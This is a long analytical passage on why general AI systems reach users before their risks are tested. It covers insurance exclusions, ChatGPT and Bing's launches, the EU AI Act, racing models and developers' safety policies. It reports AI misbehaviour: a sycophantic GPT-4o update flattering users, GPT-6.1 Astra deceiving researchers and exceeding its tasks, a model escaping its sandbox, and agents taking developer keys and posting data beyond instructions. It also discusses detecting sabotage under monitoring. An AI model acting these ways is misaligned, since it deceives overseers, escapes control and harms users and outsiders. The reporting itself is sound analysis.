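Insurers have so far been selective about taking on these risks. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard liability wording that the data company Verisk supplies to US insurers. The broadest lets an insurer exclude injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. A narrower version excludes only harms such as defamation. For some professional and management policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion that applies to almost any use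 of AI.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures. Armilla, a start-up, introduced a policy in 2025 with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses a model first, and the policy can pay out if the model later performs worse than expected, for instance if a chatbot's share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. This kind of policy suits a system with a defined job, because the insurer needs a starting level of performance to compare with. That level is much harder to set for an agent that accepts any request.

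Insurers have another reason to be careful with general models. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of a large loss in a year, an insurer can expect about ten claims and set its prices accordingly. But if all 1,000 use the same model, one fault could cause 1,000 claims at once.

If a company's insurance excludes harm caused by its AI agent, the company has to pay for that harm itself, which can encourage it to check more. This works only if the company has enough money, since a small one could go bankrupt and leave its customers with the loss. Insurance without conditions removes part of the company's reason to check. A policy that takes effect only after the agent has been tested can protect customers and delay the deployment of an untested agent.

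## Consumer chatbots: general systems released before their uses were known

ChatGPT is the strongest counterexample to the idea that wide scope delays deployment. OpenAI released it to the public with no declared purpose beyond conversation, years before anyone could test most of what people do with it. OpenAI now reports more than a billion weekly users, though many companies hesitate to let a general agent work unchecked.

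### A research preview for anyone

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". To train it, OpenAI had people write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then rank alternative replies from the model. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, which predicts which replies people will prefer, and then trained the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scored highly.

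In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) credited this kind of training with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful output, but gave no error rates for any use. The post did acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes wrote convincing but wrong answers, could fail a question and then answer a reworded version correctly, and usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking. Wrong answers were hard to fix because OpenAI had no "source of truth" to compare replies with during training, and because a more cautious model refused questions it could have answered.

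OpenAI left much of the search for other faults to its users. It asked them to report bad answers, especially ones that revealed risks it didn't know about, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. After release, the public therefore did some of the testing that a medical device maker does before approval.

According to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. Many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't realise it had launched. A developer that so badly underestimates how many people will use its system will also underestimate how much harm a fault could do.

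| Date | ChatGPT users, by OpenAI's count |
|---|---|
| Early December 2022 | 1 million in total |
| November 2023 | 100 million a week |
| August 2024 | 200 million a week |
| April 2025 | 500 million a week |
| February 2026 | 900 million a week |
| November 2026 | 1.2 billion a week |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from a statement quoted by Willison (2024), and the latest from an interview with an OpenAI product lead, summarised in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). The same interview put search-like questions to ChatGPT at about 20% of Google's volume. The counts are probably somewhat too high because, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports, OpenAI admits that it can count one person with several accounts or devices more than once. Even if a third of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, 800 million people would remain.

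### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023. It ran on GPT-4, a model that OpenAI had not yet released to the public. Microsoft had worked with GPT-4 for months and first offered the chatbot to a limited group of testers in more than 169 countries (Microsoft, 2023).

About a week later, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that 71% of ratings for the AI's answers were positive. But in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft explained that a long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Some people had chatted for two hours, often for entertainment, a use Microsoft "didn't fully envision".

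Ordinary testing can easily miss a fault that occurs only in long conversations. Suppose testers hold 10,000 conversations and 1% of them reach 15 questions. If nothing goes wrong in those 100 long conversations, the testers can conclude from the failure-free rule only that fewer than about 3% of long conversations fail. The other 9,900 conversations provide no evidence about the fault because it doesn't occur in them.

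However, Microsoft had seen the hostility before, though not the long conversations. In November 2022 a user of an earlier test version, code-named Sydney, complained on the company's forum that the chatbot had replied, "You are either desperate or delusional." The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reports that Microsoft spent months adjusting its models to prevent such replies. Fortune (2023) reports that Ben Schmidt, an executive at an information-mapping company, found the complaint after the launch, and that the AI researcher Gary Marcus publicised it. The complaint concerned an older model, so it didn't prove that the new one would behave badly, but it gave Microsoft a reason to test for hostility in more conditions before release.

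Microsoft responded by limiting users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. The limit resembled a robotaxi's operating domain, since Microsoft used it to exclude the long conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly, without waiting for a fix. It did not prevent errors in short conversations. Bing also got financial calculations wrong and failed basic questions about the current year, Fortune (2023) reported.

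### How far Google affected the timing

Google held 93% of the search market when Microsoft launched the chatbot. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, one day earlier, but Gruber (2023) noted that only Microsoft was letting real people use its product. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "a new race is starting". In another interview, quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he hoped Google would respond and wanted people to know "that we made them dance".

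Chief executives say such things to promote a product, so these remarks are weak evidence about why Microsoft chose that date. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* is stronger evidence. It summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to slow down and warned about releasing an inadequately trained model. The advice was accurate, though it came from unnamed sources and OpenAI had a competing product. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from Bing, so part of the pressure came from Microsoft's own partner.

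Microsoft also seems to have wanted such a product before the race began. A spokesperson told Futurism that the company had started testing Sydney more than a year earlier, well before ChatGPT or Bard. Critics quoted in GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) still blamed the lack of testing in long conversations on a rush to be first.

Rivalry with Google probably made Microsoft less willing to wait, but no record shows when it would have launched otherwise, so the pressure might have brought the release forward by weeks or by many months. The evidence about what happened next is clearer. After ChatGPT's release, Google set up a fast track for its ethics reviews and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept, according to a company presentation. In March 2023, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace told colleagues in an email that it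 would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things they could fix later.

Microsoft also had less to lose than Google. It had at most 7% of searches, so it risked few existing customers if its chatbot insulted people, and it could win many new ones. Google risked a business that almost everyone used. A challenger can therefore have good reason to release a product that the market leader would rather keep testing, and the release then makes waiting riskier for the leader.

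### A flattering update that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a chatbot failure. It describes how the company's checks failed for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

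OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward for the kinds of reply that ChatGPT users gave a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this reward favoured agreement. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Testing each change separately could not have revealed a fault that depended on the combination, but OpenAI also tested the combined model.

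| Check on the combined model | Result | Why it wasn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests of skills, chat and personality | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not block the release | Mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | People can like being flattered |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that it was "slightly off" | Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |

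OpenAI then released the update because the numbers were good, despite the testers' unease. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The company's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems, but it did not require updates to pass a test for sycophancy.

A larger user trial wouldn't have solved the problem. It would have measured more precisely how much users liked the update, but OpenAI needed to know whether the answers were good for them. Users have little reason to reject a mistaken answer that praises their judgement.

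The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI watched the early results over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If only a fifth of them used ChatGPT while the update was live, it reached 100 million people.

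OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when it can't measure them precisely and user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes run an extra trial with volunteers, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI doesn't mention competition in its explanation. The commercial influence it describes is the weight it gave to users' approval, which even a company without rivals might want to maximise.

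OpenAI had also missed a change in how people used ChatGPT. It wrote that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less often a year earlier. Users could start asking for advice about a marriage or a mental illness without anyone having decided that ChatGPT was ready to give it.

### Why missing evidence didn't delay release

Most errors did little harm because people could delete a bad result and try again, as in the theory of early adoption. ChatGPT was also free, so no large customer could demand test results before buying it.

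OpenAI's terms of use shifted more responsibility to users by telling them to check ChatGPT's answers and not to treat those answers as their only source of truth. No regulator had to approve the release, because ChatGPT had no declared purpose that required approval.

Software is also easy to withdraw. OpenAI replaced the flattering update within days, whereas a carmaker may need months to repair every faulty vehicle. Easy withdrawal makes early release less risky for a developer, but it can't undo decisions people made on bad advice in the meantime.

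A low average cost per answer can add up to a large total. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a week. If 5% contain a small error that wastes 10 cents' worth of the user's time, the weekly harm is $5 million. If one answer in 100 million contributes to an injury that does $5 million of harm, there are ten such injuries a week, and the weekly harm from them is $50 million. The serious errors do ten times as much total harm as the small ones, but a tester who read a million answers would have about a 1% chance of finding one.

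### Harms and lawsuits

Reports of serious harm began soon after the GPT-4o update. *Rolling Stone* described people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, argues that this pattern predated the update but that the update made it much worse. Kashmir Hill reported on people who had spiralled after asking a chatbot questions, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) then discussed the harms.

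These cases show that harm is possible, but not how often a chatbot causes it. Many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have a mental health crisis even without it, and some will talk to it during the crisis. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who didn't use it, or who used a less flattering version.

Courts have to decide individual cases without such a comparison. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and that OpenAI had cut short GPT-4o's safety testing in 2024 to launch the model a day before a Google event. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

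The Raines' case, like the Florida man's suit over medical advice, tests whether terms of use protect OpenAI from the cost of rare, serious errors. If true, the claim about Google would be direct evidence that competition shortened testing, but it is one side's allegation in a lawsuit.

### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, divides duties for general systems between the companies that make a model and those that put it to a particular use. It entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its parts take effect at different times.

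| Who | When the duties arise | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a general-purpose model | It offers the model in the EU | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data |
| Maker of a model with "systemic risk" | The model is among the most capable | Also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
| Provider of a high-risk system | The intended purpose is on the Act's list, or the system is a safety component of certain products | Manage risks, show that the system is accurate, allow human oversight and assess it before sale |
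| Organisation that uses a high-risk system | It uses the system in its work | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system and monitor it |

Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a general-purpose model doesn't have to test it for every possible use. Stricter duties begin when someone offers a system for a purpose such as hiring, education or credit assessment. As in medical device law, the provider determines the intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

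Suppose an employer buys a general assistant and sets it up to rank job applicants. The maker never offered the assistant for hiring, so it wasn't high-risk when the employer bought it. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The employer must then produce the evidence and carry out the assessment. The maker must supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly said that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

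The employer has to test only this one use, but it didn't train the model and may know little about how it works. The maker can also remove its duty to help the employer by adding a sentence to its terms. The Act's duties for organisations that use AI don't cover personal, non-professional use. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their job doesn't become responsible for testing it, and the question doesn't make the chatbot a high-risk system.

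The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment, takes a different approach to one kind of harm. It bans AI systems intended to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems with other purposes if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A company that offers a general image generator therefore can't avoid the ban by leaving this use out of the product's description. Legislators could extend the same test to other harms, but they would have to name each one, which is difficult when people use a system in ways nobody foresaw, as with two-hour conversations with Bing.

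### The postponement of the high-risk duties

The same amendment postponed most of the high-risk duties. The starting date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery, the new date is August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the first deadline it replaced. National Law Review cautions companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. The duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

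The main argument for waiting was that the tools for checking compliance were unfinished. The EU's technical standards for meeting the requirements were late, as were the member states' bodies for assessing the results, which made compliance harder than legislators had expected. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the European Commission first proposed to start the duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, with the present dates as final limits. Parliament preferred fixed dates because companies could plan around them. It adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

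The EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, expressed concern in January 2026 that the proposed delay would leave people's fundamental rights less protected while AI was changing quickly. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency. In their joint opinion, published by ANSPDCP, Romania's data protection authority, they accepted that some reasons for the delay "might be deemed at least partially objective".

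According to the law firm Reed Smith, they had feared that a movable deadline would weaken legal certainty, and the fixed dates answered that objection. They had also long opposed exempting systems already on the market, but that exemption remains. A high-risk system released before the relevant date is generally exempt from the new duties until its maker significantly changes the design. Missing standards therefore delayed the rules while the products stayed on sale, and developers have a reason to release high-risk systems before December 2027.

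## AI developers: testing before release while rivals advance

EU law requires the makers of the most capable models to test them, but it largely leaves each company to judge when a model is ready for release. A company that spends longer testing can lose customers to a faster rival. Researchers had described how such a race could go wrong long before developers published safety policies that mention their competitors.

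### A race in which both firms cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

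A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two firms with capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1. Neither knows its own capability or the other's.

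| Firm A's safety | Firm B's safety | A's chance of winning | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 100% | 59.5% | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 50% | 59.5% | 0.24 | 0.20 |

If both firms start at complete safety, A gains by cutting its safety to 90%, because the better chance of winning outweighs the new risk of disaster. B then has a reason to cut too, and the cuts continue until both firms are at 50%, where the added risk from a further cut would outweigh A's better chance of winning. Each firm still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

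With *n* teams, each team stops cutting safety at *s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*), or keeps complete safety if that figure is above 1. Suppose a team lowers *s* by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so its expected gain is *s* × *e* × *ε*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, so its expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* × *e* / *µ* = 1/*n*.

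The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know about each other:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does a higher *µ*, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. More surprisingly, the race is safest in every row when the teams know nothing about capabilities. When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but it has to cut safety until the team behind no longer wants to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. With *e* = 1, a team with a lead of 0.1 runs a 90% risk of disaster.

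AI companies are probably closer to knowing everything about their rivals' capabilities than to knowing nothing, because they publish test scores and openly compare their models. For example, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026).

The percentages depend on the strong assumptions that the race has a single finish line and that customers, courts and regulators play no part in it. Still, each firm cuts safety even though it would lose everything in a disaster, because losing the race would be just as bad for it.

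### How customers, courts and regulators reward caution

Drug makers also gain from reaching the market first, yet they don't generally race to sell untested drugs. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) think the most likely reason is that selling unsafe drugs is expensive. Customers avoid a company with a bad reputation, courts award damages, and regulators can fine the company or keep its product off the market.

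The three researchers, who all worked at OpenAI, expected these incentives to be weaker for AI. As in the past races that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, customers can't easily judge the risks, and much of the harm may fall on others. With a complex model, regulators and the developer may not know the risks either. A developer can also move to another country to escape strict rules.

Liability works poorly for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million, so it has a financial reason to spend no more than $100 million on prevention that would be worth $5 billion to society.

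Askell and colleagues are less sure than Armstrong and colleagues that being first matters so much. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and may face clearer rules. AI development may also have no end point, with companies continually competing to stay ahead. They would then deal with each other many times, which makes cooperation easier because each can respond if another breaks its word.

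By cooperation, Askell and colleagues mean that companies all keep up an acceptable level of safety work while they compete on everything else. Invented figures show why this is hard. Each number is the value to one company:

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Company rushes | 12 | 4 |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 4, although both would get 10 if they were careful. A fine of 3 for rushing would solve the problem, because it would lower the payoffs for rushing, in the bottom row, to 9 and 1.

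A weaker incentive makes the outcome depend on trust. Suppose customers prefer the safer product when they have a choice, so that rushing against a careful rival is worth 9 instead of 12. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, a company should be careful when

10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 9*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above two thirds. If being careful alone were worth 3 instead of 2, the company would need to be only 50% sure of its rival. Larger gains from mutual caution would lower the threshold too, as would larger losses when everyone rushes.

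Companies therefore have a reason to let others see how they test their models. Outside enforcement also helps. Askell and colleagues note that the US nuclear industry's inspection body is generally considered more successful than a voluntary programme in the chemical industry, possibly because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties.

To reduce the danger of a race, OpenAI promised in 2018 to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did.

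### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, and that one current tester called the change "reckless". The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

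When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's new Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It has built automated tests that "can keep up with this faster cadence", and experts still carry out slower "deep dives".

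This is a reasonable answer for some tests, but not for those whose evidence takes time to appear. A computer asking a model one question a second can get through 2,995 questions in 50 minutes, so a week is ample for that kind of test. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of whether its models help people with dangerous biology, but such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The framework itself treats any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, since people later find ways to get more out of it.

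More testing time also helps only if the company acts on what its testers notice. OpenAI failed to do so two weeks after the newspaper's report, when it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model with "High" capability could increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development.

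These requirements can change if a rival has lower standards. If another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote in April 2025, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* attaches conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
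- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The argument for the clause is that safeguards on one model achieve less when criminals can get the same help from another. But OpenAI decides whether most of the conditions hold. The last condition lets OpenAI lower its standards only after a rival has released a model with weaker ones. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 90 on some scale and a rival released a similar model whose safeguards scored 50, OpenAI could drop to 51. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on threats from advanced AI. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

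In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. On February 24, 2026, the company replaced that commitment with plans it expects to achieve alone and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

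Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

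In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

1. **Unclear test results.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The same tests didn't show that the risk was high.
2. **Politics.** The US government had shifted its attention towards competitiveness and growth, and action on AI safety was slow.
3. **Protections no company can build alone.** A RAND report calls the security needed against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible", and says it will probably take help from the national security community.

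The new policy still includes commitments to delay "highly capable" models in some cases, depending on what competitors do. These are roughly models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
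| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

No row includes a promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the most danger in that situation, and a promise to wait would disadvantage Anthropic most there. If two companies both made the promise in the second row, and neither had strong evidence about the other, both could keep it without waiting.

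According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by any AI company worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

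The critics have a strong point about trust. A promise to pause is useful to rivals mainly as evidence of what a company will do when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before facing that situation. It then issued three more versions of the policy by May 26, according to its own list. The earlier promise did have an effect, however. Anthropic says it developed better filters against misuse to comply, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

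### Models that developers held back

OpenAI has nevertheless delayed and withheld models. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in a forthcoming model called Astra. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored its reasoning for signs of risky actions.

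Twenty-seven days later, OpenAI began to release the model, now called GPT-6 Astra. It offered Astra only to businesses at first, and said this was its first model to cross the Critical threshold. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, pointed out that the company chose to release it despite that warning.

OpenAI restricted its work because it couldn't rule out a danger, which supports the idea that missing evidence delays general systems. The case also shows that one dangerous ability can delay a general model's harmless uses, since most people who wanted Astra had no interest in breaking into computers. A developer can reduce this problem by restricting particular requests instead of the whole model. Since May 2025, Anthropic has used filters on relevant models to block help with chemical and biological weapons, with exemptions for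 some trusted users.

On September 28 OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model was more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. In internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

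OpenAI had also paused the training of its most advanced models a few days earlier. This was its second halt in three months, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, which dates the first to July, after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported a pause on August 18, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment.

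| Restriction | Start | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological weapons | May 2025 | No end date; the February 2026 policy keeps them |
| OpenAI's first halt to training | July or August 2026 | Less than three months |
| OpenAI's restrictions on work with Astra | August 7, 2026 | 27 days from the announcement to the first release |
| OpenAI's second halt to training | Late September 2026 | Until OpenAI is "confident that we have additional safeguards" |
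| OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28, 2026 | A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had appeared within 50 days |

The date for the successor comes from Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Apart from Anthropic's filters, the restrictions whose length is known lasted weeks or a few months, much less than a typical wait for a new drug or aircraft. They were still long for an industry where OpenAI launched three GPT-6 models in September.

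Those launches also made it easier for OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. The company already had a new model on sale that it considered better than Anthropic's best, so it could forgo an improvement without giving up its place in the market. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a team with a larger lead can take more safety precautions. The decision shows that a developer under competitive pressure will sometimes wait, but a company that had fallen behind might have decided differently.

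Delaying a release doesn't prevent harm during development. OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. An agent with internet access can affect outsiders before it is released, so its developer has to verify some of its behaviour before the main tests begin.

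### Proposals to wait together

Each of these pauses applied to only one company. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him.

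In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The 90-day wait applies to a model's use inside the company, where a faulty agent could damage its successors before any customer saw it. That is about half the time testers had for GPT-4, and far more than the few days reported in 2025. Suppose a developer gave the new model 1,000 closely watched tasks a day, none of which fed into the next model. If reviewers found no sabotage in 90 days, the developer could be 95% confident that the model sabotages fewer than about one task in 30,000. This assumes that the reviewers would recognise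 sabotage and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is watching.

A rule that makes competing developers all wait before release removes the main disadvantage of waiting alone, which is falling behind rivals. However, a developer in a country without the rule could still catch up, and inspectors would need to see how companies use their models internally.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He was accusing established companies of seeking rules that protect them from competition. The charge is plausible because testing has fixed costs. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 20% for one with $100 million.

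A law could exempt smaller developers, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing them unnecessary work. But a rule that protects the leading companies can also make the race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from five teams to two cuts the risk of disaster from 80% to 50% when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities. Evidence that Anthropic would profit from the law therefore doesn't settle whether the law would reduce risk.

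Companies that try to arrange a slowdown themselves also risk antitrust lawsuits. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

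Antitrust law is meant to stop companies from harming customers by agreeing not to compete, for example on price. Askell and colleagues argue that a shared minimum of safety work is different, because companies can still compete to build better products. A joint slowdown is harder to defend that way, since it delays the products. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

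If a law imposed the wait, companies would not have to agree on it among themselves, but the US government has shown little interest in slowing down. Condon reports that Trump said in September the country would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and would stay ahead.

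## Military AI: deployment under pressure from war and rival states

An army that waits for test results may lose soldiers, or even a war. Competitive pressure should therefore be stronger in war than in most markets, and Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their forecast of slow adoption. The US military has detailed rules for testing autonomous weapons, but they don't cover Maven, a system that helps staff find and choose targets. Maven reportedly included a general language model when the US went to war with Iran in February 2026.

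### What Directive 3000.09 requires

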